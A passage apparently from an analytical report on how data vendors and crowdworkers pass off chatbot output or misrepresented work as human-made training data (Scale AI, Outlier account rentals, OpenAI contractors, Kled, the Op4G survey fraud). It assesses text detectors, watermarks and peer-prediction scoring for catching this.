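Suppose the method flags 10% of the project's items, and it catches 60% of the model-written ones (s). If it also wrongly flags 3% of the human-written ones (f), the true share of model-written items is about 12%. If f is zero, the share is about 17%, and if f is 6%, it is about 7%. Most of the crowdwork studies had no supervised group doing the same task, so their figures could be off by similar amounts.

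Chat histories would be better evidence, as they were on Prolific, but refusals can make the estimate too uncertain to be useful. If 70% of contractors share their histories and 5% of their items are model output, the share for the whole project could be anywhere from 3.5% to 33.5%, assuming everyone delivers the same amount. To limit refusals, the auditor would have to pay well for the histories, keep names from the vendor and promise that nobody will lose work over the findings.

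Finally, the auditor has to check what the workers were allowed to do. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which built a large set of preference labels, let its annotators consult search engines and models such as GPT-4o and Claude. An audit that only looked for signs of chatbot use would flag many of their labels, even though the buyer had agreed to it and nobody had passed off synthetic data as human-made.

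## What is known about data vendors and marketplaces

Without audits of this kind, outsiders learn what happens at vendors from leaked documents, company statements, anonymous workers and the occasional criminal case. Most of this evidence concerns workers who cheated a vendor. The clearest case of a company cheating its clients comes from market research, where people rather than models produced the fake data.

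### Scale AI's work for Google

Scale AI was supposed to use specialists in Bulba Experts, its programme to help train Google's AI systems. In 2025 the magazine Inc. obtained internal documents about the programme. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* reports that these documents describe a flood of "spam" from workers between March 2023 and April 2024. The spam included gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes", presumably step-by-step reasoning that workers had ChatGPT write.

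Scale knew about this at the time, since supervisors were advised to check submissions with ZeroGPT, a tool meant to recognise ChatGPT's writing. A former manager at Remotasks, one of Scale's platforms, told Inc. that clients often required workers to have certain degrees, but that nobody checked. The manager also recalled that Scale once assigned the team 800 spammers, who spammed every task. Former contractors said that Scale often paid spammers because it couldn't catch them all. Some of those it caught came back by using a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location.

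This is fairly good evidence that workers cheated Scale, but it doesn't establish that Scale cheated Google. Scale's spokesperson, Joe Osborne, told Inc. that its story was full of inaccuracies and that "we had clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before customers received anything. Inc. concluded only that the episode "raises the question" of whether unqualified workers had muddied Google's data (quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management*, 2025).

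Osborne may be right about the safeguards even if some spam reached Google. If 30% of submissions were spam and Scale removed 90% of it, about 4% of the delivered items would still be spam. If Scale removed 99%, about 0.4% would be. The former manager said there weren't enough people to track down spammers, which makes 4% more plausible than 0.4%. Only Scale and Google have the delivered files, so nobody else can check.

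The missing degree checks are a separate problem from laundering. If Scale promised Google workers with particular degrees and didn't check that they had them, it misled Google even about answers that workers wrote entirely by hand. Google might have minded that as much as laundering.

Another leak shows how Scale kept track of suspected cheats. Business Insider found 85 of the company's documents on Google Docs, open to anyone with the link. Ticong (2025) reports in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* that spreadsheets listed workers' email addresses beside labels such as "high quality" and "cheating", and that one file was titled "move all cheating taskers". Other documents named workers whom Scale had "mistakenly banned". Ticong doesn't explain what counted as cheating, which might have included sharing an account as well as using a chatbot. Anyone with the link could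 also edit some of the files, so workers could perhaps have changed their own labels, but there is no sign that anyone did. Scale said it was investigating and had disabled public sharing.

### The trade in verified accounts

A vendor gains little from interviewing applicants and checking their passports if someone else then does the work. Reporters for AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* joined Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people buy, sell and rent accounts on data-work platforms, most often Outlier. Outlier sets pay based on each country's customary rates, so an account registered in Spain or Canada can earn far more than one registered in India.

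In one test, a reporter posed as a Spanish resident called Bartolome. Felix, a man with a Kenyan phone number, wanted to open an Outlier account using Bartolome's identity. Because Outlier checks for VPNs, Felix connected through a residential proxy, a service that makes internet traffic seem to come from an ordinary home. Outlier texted Bartolome's Spanish phone and then asked for photo ID, at which point the reporter stopped. Felix claimed to get ten false accounts ready for work every day.

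In another test, the reporters advertised for someone to work on an Outlier account in return for 40% of its earnings. Six people in Kenya were interested. One of them, Victor, said the owner of a Canadian account already paid him 50%. Another seller quoted a rate of $35 an hour. At that rate, a worker on a 40% share would get $14 an hour, and the owner, who does none of the work, would get $21.

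The sellers were anonymous and had reason to exaggerate, and at least one was probably a thief. He took $100 from the reporters, demanded another $50 and never handed over the account he had promised. But the trade clearly extends beyond a few sellers. Business Insider, quoted in Briefly's *AI training is booming*, found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters flagged the problem.

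AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be sure that the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks. Outlier didn't answer directly, but said that every worker must pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts. It evidently catches some, because another Kenyan who ran a team of workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

In these cases, the account owner and the hidden worker deceive the vendor, which may unknowingly pass the false information on to its client. The work may still be human-made. If a Kenyan chemist writes every answer by hand on a Canadian's account, the client gets human data with false information about who wrote it. This may do no harm in chemistry, but it would spoil a dataset about which answers Canadians prefer.

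The trade in accounts makes laundering more tempting, because a worker who loses an account can buy another. In the earlier example of a $15 task, catching one chatbot answer in twenty was enough to deter cheating if dismissal cost the worker $250. If a replacement account costs only the $150 that the thief wanted in total, the vendor would have to catch at least one in twelve. Losing one account also matters little to someone who runs 40.

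*The Secret Life of Data Labelers* describes private WhatsApp groups where workers exchange advice on how to use AI models to do tasks, hide their location and keep several accounts in case they lose one.

### OpenAI's dismissed contractors

More recently, Cox (2026) spoke to three people who worked on OpenAI's models and obtained internal documents for *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. One document showed that the projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. Two of the three people said that workers had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor admitted using AI, telling Cox "I just needed a little boost", and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

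In this case the workers deceived their employers and, through them, OpenAI. The employers knew this happened, since they had reviewers looking for it. Written instructions for reviewers banned AI detection tools, including GPTZero, as unreliable. They also banned reviewers from using AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. Reviewers had to judge the overall pattern of someone's work and keep their reasons secret. They looked for signs such as repetitive words, too many dashes and suspiciously fast work. This is almost the opposite of the advice to Scale's supervisors, who relied on a detection tool.

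Two of the contractors had worked for Mercor. The company told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse and that it immediately removes anyone it has confirmed used AI on a task. It didn't explain what counts as confirmation. Reviewers often post an example in a Slack channel and ask colleagues whether it is AI-generated, and one contractor said the answer is usually yes. Since people post only the examples that look suspicious, these answers are weak evidence of how much of the work comes from a model or how often the reviewers are wrong.

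Mercor's statement also covered only what happens to the worker, not what happens to the answers the worker had already delivered. If a worker who always uses a chatbot delivers 20 items on average before being dismissed, as in the earlier example, a vendor that deletes only the last answer leaves 95% of the laundered work in the dataset. To fix this, the vendor would have to recheck everything the worker had done and perhaps refund the client.

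The number of dismissals doesn't measure how common cheating is, because it also depends on how hard reviewers look. One contractor told Cox that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught", but even an exact count would have this problem. A vendor may dismiss few workers because few cheat or because its reviewers miss the cheating.

Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies and rated answers at random or deliberately chose the worst one. These ratings are useless, but they are still human data.

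### Kled and the exclusion of Nigeria

Kled, a start-up that buys photos and other data from the public and sells them to AI labs, withdrew its app from Nigeria in May 2026 and blocked Nigerian internet addresses because of fraud. Pluboard's *Data startup Kled exits Nigeria citing widespread fraud and fake IDs* quotes a statement in which the founder, Avi Patel, put the Nigerian fraud rate at about 95%. Users had uploaded black screens, duplicate photos, pictures from the internet and AI-generated images. The rate was below 10% in Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines, where Kled had many more users.

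Here the sellers allegedly tried to cheat the marketplace, and the only evidence is the company's own statement. Patel didn't say whether any of the fraudulent uploads had reached Kled's customers. The company also has an interest in looking strict, since it wants AI labs to trust its data.

The 95% figure is hard to interpret because Kled hasn't explained how it was calculated. It covers several kinds of bad upload, so AI-generated images could be most of the total or a small part of it. Some of the duplicates may have been accidental. If Kled mainly examined uploads that already looked suspicious, the rate among all uploads would be lower. Patel's other numbers were also rough. The statement mentioned "thousands" of fake Japanese identity documents over a weekend, but *Data Startup Kled Flees Nigeria After 95% of Uploads Flagged as Fraudulent* (Sakwa K, 2026) quotes Patel's estimate of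 more than 500 in 48 hours.

Even if 95% of the uploads were fraudulent, the share of fraudulent sellers could be much lower. Kled claims about 3 million uploads a day from 200,000 people, or 15 per person. Suppose half of the Nigerian sellers were honest and each uploaded 15 files a day. The fraud rate would reach 95% if the other half each uploaded 285 fraudulent files a day, which is easy with copied or generated images.

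Kled's decision may still have made financial sense. Suppose a genuine photo is worth 10 cents to Kled and checking any upload costs 1 cent. At a fraud rate of 95%, checking 100 uploads costs $1 and finds five genuine photos, worth 50 cents. At a rate of 10%, the same check finds 90 genuine photos, worth $9. Patel said that the start-up couldn't afford to handle so much bad data, and described the withdrawal as temporary.

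But Kled could have lowered the cost without excluding anyone. Limiting every seller to 15 uploads a day until it had checked their first batch would have cut the fraud rate in the example from 95% to 50%, and each dollar of checking would have found $5 worth of photos. Kled could also have kept the sellers who already had a good record after several months. Instead, it excluded the whole country, so honest sellers lost this source of income because of what other people had uploaded, and they could not have prevented it. Kled judged each seller by the national average and offered nothing, which is an extreme form of the lemons problem.

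Excluding sellers by country may even raise the share of cheats among those who remain. People who are willing to photoshop a passport may also be willing to rent a foreign internet address, while most honest sellers will just leave. Scale had tried something similar. Landymore reports that memos and guidelines in Inc.'s documents called for refusing or removing workers from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Scale's Remotasks left Kenya in March 2024, and AlgorithmWatch suggests this may be why so many Kenyans now offer to work on other people's accounts. If so, Scale can no longer identify workers it could identify before it left.

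### Op4G and Slice, a proven fraud by vendors

The evidence in these cases is strongest against individual workers and sellers, except at the survey companies Op4G and Slice, whose own executives organised the fraud.

Op4G, short for "Opinions for Good", began in 2010, promising to split each survey payment between the respondent and a charity. Clients hired it to find and survey people who met their requirements, which could be difficult. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Hampshire, in *Eight Defendants Indicted in International Conspiracy to Bill $10 Million*, three senior leaders, Frank Hayden, Daniel Harriman and Frank Nappo, decided in 2014 to increase revenue by fabricating the data.

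The conspirators recruited people they called "ants", who pretended to be genuine respondents and filled in surveys for a small fee. Some conspirators also took large numbers of surveys themselves and were paid significant sums. To avoid detection, they exchanged instructions on how to answer the questions that screened out unsuitable people, how long to spend on each survey and how to hide an internet address with a VPN. Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a 'gut punch' for researchers* reports that the ants came from the United States, Serbia, India and Brazil, and that the companies often mixed their answers with real ones, which they called "scrambling the eggs".

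Around 2018 the group moved the operation to a new company, which became Slice. The fraud ended after Kristen Tripphahn, who joined Op4G as chief operating officer in February 2022, discovered it about six months later and became a whistleblower. Prosecutors announced charges against eight people in April 2025.

Op4G and Slice billed clients more than $10 million for work that contained fabricated data, according to *Third Man Pleads Guilty*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Hampshire. In later years, about 90% of their revenue came from false data. WZID's *Rye man pleads guilty in multi-million dollar fraud scheme* (2026) reports at least 64 alleged victims, including Seattle Children's Hospital, several universities and Google.

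Four of the eight defendants pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in 2026: Hayden and Harriman in February, Ryan Stoudt by early March and Nappo by early August. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. The judge scheduled sentencing for Hayden on 12 May, Harriman on 15 June and Stoudt on 25 June, but there seem to be no published reports of the sentences. The charges against the other four defendants remain allegations.

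The ants made up the survey answers themselves, so the companies were, strictly speaking, selling human-made data. The deception was about who the respondents were and whether their answers were sincere. A client who wanted the views of young cancer patients was no better off with an ant's answers than with a chatbot's.

The fraud damaged research. In June 2026 the *Journal of Adolescent and Young Adult Oncology* retracted a 2023 study of how social media supports young adults with cancer. Its authors couldn't establish that their data was fake, but had "lost confidence in the conclusions drawn". A University of Chicago team had collected data from 3,200 people through Op4G for two studies during the COVID-19 pandemic. When Retraction Watch asked about the studies, the university replied that it would take any appropriate steps.

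David Victorson, a psychologist at Northwestern University, hired Op4G in 2020 for a project to create a standard measure of mindfulness. He was about to submit the main paper when he learned of the charges. An FBI agent told him that some of the companies' data was real, but that there was no way to know how much of his was. Victorson scrapped all of it, then collected and analysed a new set. His main findings stayed the same, though the numbers changed slightly.

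The suspect data had led to roughly the right conclusions, which might reassure people who think only usefulness matters, but Victorson could find that out only by repeating the survey. The data is also a good example of a credence good, because he had analysed it and written it up without discovering that anything was wrong.

Op4G's reputation didn't protect him either. He had worked with the company since 2013 and been pleased with the results. Hayden lived in his town, and Stoudt, the vice-president for sales, used to visit to eat burgers and talk about football.

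### How long a similar fraud could last in AI data

No evidence about Scale, Mercor or Kled proves that a vendor knowingly sold model output as human work. The documents about Scale come closest. They show that Scale knew workers were submitting model output, but not that it knowingly delivered any. To prove fraud, a prosecutor would have to show that the vendor meant to deceive its client. A vendor that accepts suspicious work and never checks it may profit from laundering without leaving evidence of such intent.

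The evidence also comes largely from contractors and the documents they can see. Contractors know when colleagues use chatbots or reviewers dismiss someone, but probably wouldn't know if an executive added generated answers to a delivery after they finished their part. At Op4G, even the new chief operating officer took six months to discover what was happening.

The earlier calculation about vendors' reputations used chances of 5% and 20% that clients would discover a fraud in any half-year. The length of the Op4G fraud gives a rough check on those figures. Op4G and Slice kept their fraud going for at least ten years, or 20 half-years, before prosecutors announced the charges. A fraud would have about a 1% chance of lasting that long if the chance of discovery were 20% per half-year, and a 36% chance if it were 5%. The lower figure therefore looks more realistic, at least for small companies,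 though one case can't establish the true rate and a company with thousands of contractors may find it harder to keep a secret.

At that rate, a vendor that began selling chatbot answers as human work when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 would have had about a 34% chance of exposure by the end of 2026. If a client initially thinks there is a 20% chance that its vendor is doing this, learning that nobody has exposed the vendor should lower that only to about 14%. A conviction would take even longer. Prosecutors charged the Op4G defendants more than two and a half years after Tripphahn discovered the fraud, and the first guilty pleas took almost another year.

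A fraud that used models might be harder to uncover because it would need fewer people. Op4G had to recruit, coach and pay ants in several countries, and any of them could have talked. A vendor with access to a good model might need only a manager and an engineer. It could also mix generated answers with real ones, as Op4G did with its ants' answers, so it wouldn't have to fool clients about every item.

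Payment records would be harder to disguise. A vendor that generates a tenth of its deliveries has nobody to pay for that tenth, so an auditor who could match each item to a payment would find gaps. Op4G might have passed a crude version of this check, since it did pay its "ants". But an auditor would probably also have seen in its records that a few insiders were collecting money for an implausible number of surveys.

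## Whether a buyer can tell human work from model output

A buyer needs the vendor's accounts to match deliveries to payments, but it can start by examining the file it has already received. If the file contains prose, the wording may show that a model wrote it. The vendor may also have records of how each worker produced an answer. Preference labels have no wording to examine, so the buyer has to compare workers' choices with one another.

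### What text detectors measure

A text detector gives a passage a score, usually between 0 and 1, and flags it as model-written if the score reaches a threshold. One of the simplest methods, according to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), is to have a language model estimate how likely each word was, given the words before it, and then average the estimates. A high average suggests model output because chatbots tend to pick likely words, but so do people who write plain, conventional prose.

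The commercial detector Pangram uses a neural network trained to distinguish human texts from close counterparts written by models. Because the counterparts have the same subjects as the human texts, the network has to learn differences in style.

Raising a detector's threshold for flagging text as model-written reduces false alarms but lets more model output through. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest that a buyer decide what rate of false alarms it can accept, set each detector's threshold to stay within that limit, and see which detector catches the most model output. They tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages, including news, reviews, novels and résumés from before 2020, and on matching passages from four models. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the model-written ones, depending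 on the model. GPTZero flagged 0.7% of the human passages and missed up to 2.9% of the model-written ones. An older open-source detector flagged 95% of the human passages.

Newer models haven't made ordinary chatbot prose much harder to recognise. The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on passages of about 500 words. When a model wrote from a short prompt, no detector missed more than 2 of 297 passages. When the model imitated a particular author, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of all passages and 24% to 29% of the scientific ones. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 19, 16 of them fiction.

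For Pangram and GPTZero, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 0.6%. The passages came from only 99 authors, so if a detector that mislabels one passage by an author also mislabels that author's other passages, the rate could be as high as 3%.

Two smaller checks had similar results. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no errors by Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human and 200 model-written texts, and *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranked Pangram first of seven detectors. But in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Pangram and GPTZero disagreed on 118 of 1,000 news articles, 108 of which only Pangram flagged. University of Florida (2026) describes a paper that calls commercial detectors "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts".

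Short texts are harder to judge. On passages of under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still did well in most genres, but GPTZero missed up to 20% of restaurant reviews and Originality.ai returned an error for some passages. NeurIPS (2026), a large AI conference, tried Pangram on ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT. Pangram flagged all of the text when it examined 250 to 350 words at a time, 91% at about 100 words, and 62% at about 50 words. A contractor's typed reason for a grade may be no longer than about 50 words.

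A detector's advertised accuracy may be unreliable. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Workado of advertising its detector as 98% accurate when independent testing on general-purpose content had found it to be 53% accurate, barely better than guessing. The FTC alleged that Workado's model had learned to classify only academic text. The final order, issued in August 2025 (Goodman and Metrey, 2025, *Hudson Cook Enforcement Alert*), bars Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence.

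Even an honestly reported accuracy figure applies only to the kind of text tested. None of these tests covered legal briefs, grading rubrics or financial models. A developer that buys such work would need to measure the error rates itself, using supervised contractors as in the audit described earlier.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a chatbot's provider adds while the model is writing. The model often has several suitable words to choose from, and the watermarking software uses a secret key and the preceding words to favour some of them slightly. Someone with the key can work out which words the software would have favoured and count how many appear.

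Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* compares human writing to a series of fair coin tosses, because favoured words turn up in it about half the time by chance. In a simple version with one toss per token, the share of favoured words over n tokens has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). Suppose favoured words make up 55% of watermarked text. Over 400 tokens the standard deviation is 2.5 percentage points, so 55% is two standard deviations above the human average, and about one human text in 44 would reach it. Over 1,600 tokens it is four standard deviations above, and only about one human text in 30,000 would reach it. The buyer can therefore choose the false-alarm rate in advance, provided the text is long enough.

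Watermarks spread in 2026 because the EU's AI Act requires providers to make generated text detectable by software. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that Anthropic is marking text worldwide, but only from models it launched in the EU after 2 August. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, reports that OpenAI is marking ChatGPT's text only in the EU, while companies that build on its models can opt in to watermarking. Text that a contractor in Ohio copied from ChatGPT would therefore probably have no watermark.

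The watermark is also weak in much of what developers buy. Factual passages and code give the model few choices of words, as Android Authority explains. The EU's marking code excludes texts of under 200 tokens, according to the United Nations University. OpenAI's own tests show that editing can weaken its watermark. A buyer also needs access to each provider's detector. Anthropic has promised a detection service "soon", while OpenAI is offering access to researchers first, according to its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. A watermark would be strong evidence that a particular company's model was involved, but its absence is very weak evidence that a human wrote the text.

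Buyers of photos and recordings have slightly better means of checking, because OpenAI offers public tools for identifying images and audio from its own models.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a developer scans 10,000 items, of which 10% are model output. Its detector catches 90% of model output and wrongly flags 2% of human work. It flags 900 of the 1,000 model-written items and 180 of the 9,000 human ones, so 180 of the 1,080 flags, or one in six, are false. In general, if p is the share of model output, s the share of it that the detector catches and f the share of human work that it wrongly flags, then

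share of flags that are correct = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The table shows what happens to the 10,000 items when p and f change but s stays at 90%.

| Model output in the data | Correct flags | False flags if f is 2% | False flags if f is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 10 |
| 10% | 900 | 180 | 9 |
| 50% | 4,500 | 100 | 5 |

If only 1% of the items are model output, roughly the rate in the Prolific chat histories, a detector with a 2% error rate is wrong about more than two-thirds of the items it flags. A developer that scans a mostly honest vendor's work could easily conclude that the vendor has a problem.

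A single flag is even weaker evidence against a worker who has delivered many items. Someone who writes 100 answers honestly has an 87% chance of at least one false flag when f is 2%. Counting all of a worker's flags is fairer, because the honest worker can expect two, while someone who launders everything can expect 90. If the vendor investigates only people with at least ten flags, an honest worker has about one chance in 29,000 of being investigated. Someone who launders a fifth of their items would get about 20 flags and almost certainly be investigated, but someone who launders one item in twenty would usually stay below the threshold.

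These odds assume that the detector's mistakes are independent, which is probably too generous. A detector may repeatedly flag the work of someone who naturally writes like a chatbot, and other detectors may flag it too. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) reports that a prospective client told Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, that several detectors had flagged her writing sample. McGraw says she wrote it entirely herself.

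### Records of how a worker wrote the answer

A second kind of evidence can help separate correct flags from false ones. Suppose the vendor in the example also logs large pastes, which occur in 80% of the model-written items and 10% of the human ones. If pasting is unrelated to the detector's mistakes, 720 model-written items and 18 human ones will both be flagged and contain a large paste. Acting only on these items reduces the share of false accusations from 17% to 2.4%, but the vendor catches 72% of the model output instead of 90%.

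If a worker pastes text, that shows only that it came from somewhere else, possibly the worker's own notes. Keystroke logs show more, because people who compose as they type usually pause, delete words and go back to change earlier sentences. But the logs are evidence only of who or what entered the text, and someone may type words they didn't compose.

Timing can sometimes rule out human work, since nobody composes and types a 600-word legal analysis in two minutes. But a long completion time doesn't prove that a person did the work. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the suspected model users took longer than the other participants. Screen recordings that show a chatbot in use are close to direct proof, but they cover only the device that the vendor records. They also capture whatever else is on the screen, and the lawsuits against Mercor illustrate that risk.

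Researchers who hire crowdworkers rely heavily on impressions to identify model output. In a survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 researchers had seen crowdworkers use models. Of these, 28 cited a chatbot-like style, 28 cited unusually fast work, and nine said workers had told them, while only five had used a detector. Usually nobody has measured how often reviewers are wrong when they judge by style.

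For a 2026 track for papers that argue a position, NeurIPS let authors use AI only for copy-editing or similarly minor changes. It rejected 178 submissions outright, using Pangram's scores and, in some cases, other evidence such as the authors' own declarations. Authors of another 123 could appeal by supplying a version history that showed the paper before AI edits, just after the main AI edits and in its final form. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance. A vendor could require the same evidence for expensive work, but it should tell contractors before they start, because an honest contractor may not otherwise keep drafts.

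### Edited drafts

A detector may give much the same result for an answer that someone worked out and had a chatbot polish as for one the chatbot wrote entirely. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a model polish published abstracts and also write new ones from the articles. For abstracts from 2013 to 2015, the detector Pangram flagged none of the originals, 64% of the polished versions and 97% of the model-written ones. The corresponding figures for GPTZero were 0%, 38% and 84%.

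Companies also sell software that helps model text evade detection. After Karr and colleagues ran the model's text through one such product, Pangram and GPTZero flagged less than 4% of it. A worker who has a chatbot tidy their own answer may therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who sets out to deceive. Jabarian and Imas had found a year earlier that Pangram largely withstood a different product, so a detector that resists one method of evasion may fail against another.

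NeurIPS got a more reassuring result for edited text when it tested Pangram on ten 100-word passages from papers that predate ChatGPT. None of the edits NeurIPS permitted, such as proofreading, caused a flag. Karr and colleagues had told their model to improve the prose and make at least some changes, which goes further than proofreading. Pangram may therefore flag rewriting but not corrections. That would suit a buyer who ordered human prose, but not one who wanted a nurse's medical knowledge and didn't mind a model translating it.

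Some detectors offer a "mixed" verdict for text that is part human and part model output, but it is less reliable than an "AI" verdict. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) examined essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT existed. GPTZero and Pangram rarely labelled them "AI", but counting "mixed" verdicts too made false alarms much more common. For GPTZero, counting low-confidence verdicts as well raised the false-alarm rate about tenfold. Watermarks have a similar problem. Axios notes that a human draft could carry one after Claude cleans it up.

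*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* argues that nobody can reliably enforce a rule that allows people to polish their writing with a model but forbids them to have the model write it. A total ban is easier to enforce by checking the finished text, but it excludes experts who need help writing in English.

### Labels without text

Peer prediction is one way to check choices that contain no prose. It scores workers by how their answers relate to other workers' answers, without needing the correct answers. The idea is that an honest and informative answer helps predict other people's answers (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026, *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*).

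If only 5% of comments are toxic, workers who always answer "not toxic" will agree every time without reading anything, so counting agreement isn't enough. A common form of peer prediction therefore starts with how often two workers agree on the same question and subtracts how often their answers to different questions match. This way, workers who always give the same answer earn nothing.

Ordinary peer prediction can rate workers who copy the same chatbot above honest workers. Each worker's score is how often they agree with another worker on the same question, minus how often they agree across different questions. Suppose two honest workers are each independently right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer yes. Both are right on 64% of the questions and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. They agree half the time across different questions, so each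 scores 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. If two other workers copy a chatbot that also answers yes half the time, they always agree on the same question and agree half the time across different ones. Each scores 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50, nearly three times the honest workers' score.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, correct for this by taking a model's answers into account. The buyer has a model answer the questions, then sorts them into two piles by whether the model answered yes or no. For each question a worker answered, the buyer picks a second worker who also answered it and adds a point if the two agree. The buyer then picks a different question from the same pile that the second worker also answered, and subtracts a point if the second worker's answer to it matches the first worker's answer to the original question. The first worker's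 score is the mean of the two piles' average results, weighted by each pile's share of the questions.

A worker who copies the model gives the same answer to every question in a pile. That answer matches other workers' answers as often across different questions as on the same question, so the copier scores 0. Honest workers still score 0.18 if the model's answers are unrelated to the correct ones, because the correct answers in each pile are then still half yes and half no.

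The honest workers' advantage shrinks as the model gets better. If the model is right 80% of the time, 80% of the questions in the yes pile really have the answer yes. Two honest workers then agree across different questions 56% of the time, and their score falls to 0.12. If the model is right 95% of the time, it falls to 0.03. With one comparison per question, a buyer would need about 60 questions to separate a score of 0.18 from a copier's 0 by two standard errors, about 130 for a score of 0.12, and about 1,200 for 0.03. Comparing each answer with several colleagues' answers would reduce the number of questions needed. For preference labels, the right answer is what people prefer, so the method weakens only as models get better at predicting those preferences.

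The method assumes that the questions are independent and of the same kind, that more than one worker answers each, and that human judgment is the standard. A buyer that normally pays for one label per comparison would have to buy a second label for some comparisons.

The buyer's model must also give answers similar to those of the chatbot that cheating workers use. A guarantee against every kind of cheating would require the buyer's model answers to account for nearly all the agreement among chatbots' answers and between chatbots' and people's answers. Zhang and colleagues found that this condition generally failed, even with repeated answers from one model. A weaker condition is enough against workers who copy some or all of their answers. After allowing for the buyer's model answers, people's answers must still have more in common with each other than chatbots' answers have with each other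 or with people's. This generally held when the buyer and the cheating workers used the same model. A buyer that doesn't know which chatbot workers use can calculate a score with each of several models and keep the lowest.

Zhang and colleagues used two sets of real labels. In one, Mechanical Turk workers had marked 3,459 social media comments as hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers per comment. In the other, Prolific workers had made 10,461 comparisons between two model answers, with four people per comparison. The researchers treated all these workers as honest, then replaced some with simulated cheats who copied GPT-4, answered at random or mostly gave the most common label. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen honest worker outscores a randomly chosen cheat, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The first figure is the average over many mixtures of cheats, and one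 mixture in ten scored below the figure in brackets.

| Labels | Ordinary peer prediction | With the model's answers taken into account |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.84 (0.75) | 0.85 (0.81) |
| Offensive | 0.92 (0.88) | 0.94 (0.91) |
| Toxic | 0.89 (0.83) | 0.91 (0.87) |
| Preferences between answers | 0.70 (0.43) | 0.85 (0.77) |

The improvement is small for the comments but large for preferences. Even so, the method ranks an honest worker below a cheat in about 15% of preference pairs, so a low score justifies little more than checking the worker more closely. The cheats were also simulated, and GPT-4 is far weaker than the chatbots workers can use now.

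A worker who copies half of their answers scores about half as much as a fully honest one, if the other workers are honest. The method can't rule out workers who form their own judgment and then blend it with a chatbot's. Zhang and colleagues proved that such blended answers can sometimes score higher than honest ones when chatbots' answers have something in common that the buyer's model doesn't capture. These workers have already done the task, so cheating saves them little effort. A more likely problem is that workers read the chatbot's answer first and are swayed by it, as crowdworkers were when researchers showed them a model's suggested labels.

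Qiu and colleagues apply peer prediction to written answers. A language model estimates the probability of one answer before and after seeing a second answer. The second answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the later estimate to the earlier one. If the probability rises from 1% to 4%, the score is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.4. They tested the method on answers from models rather than paid workers. With paid workers, a buyer would again have to allow for what a chatbot would have written.

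### Where detection can deter cheating

Imperfect detection can still deter cheating. In the earlier example, cheating saves $29 an item. If the buyer catches one laundered item in twenty, getting caught must cost the worker at least $580 to deter cheating. If the buyer catches 90%, a loss of about $32 is enough, which is roughly the profit on seven honest items at $5 each. But if workers disguise the text and the buyer catches only 4%, the loss must be at least $725, or the profit on 145 honest items.

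Detection is most useful when the contract forbids model writing and the data is ordinary prose of several hundred words, such as essays and written explanations. It should deter workers who would paste in a chatbot's answer to save time, but it will do much less against organised sellers who have learned to evade it. Jabarian and Imas put Pangram's average fee for scanning a passage at about 2.3 cents, so checking 10,000 passages would cost around $230. Developers can run the scan themselves rather than rely on the vendor.

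For preference labels, a buyer could deter wholesale copying if each worker judges a couple of hundred comparisons that other people also judge. The buyer could base bonuses on the scores from these shared comparisons, which would give workers a reason to make their own choices without the buyer having to accuse anyone on weak evidence. This will work only while people's preferences remain hard for models to predict.

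A developer can rarely identify human work from the finished file alone when it contains short justifications, code, calculations, or expert documents that a model may have polished with permission. The developer also needs evidence of how the worker produced it. The vendor usually holds that evidence, so the developer must either trust the vendor's records or pay for provenance records that someone else can verify.

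## What hidden model output does to preference labels and red-team data

Preference labels and red-team data are evidence of what people want and what they would try, which a chatbot can only guess. A physics answer, by contrast, may be correct even if the developer doesn't notice that a chatbot wrote it.

A chatbot may usually guess correctly which response people prefer. But if it is right 85% of the time, the developer is paying people for the other 15% of labels, and a worker who copies the chatbot gets all of those wrong.

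### How a hidden share changes a reward model

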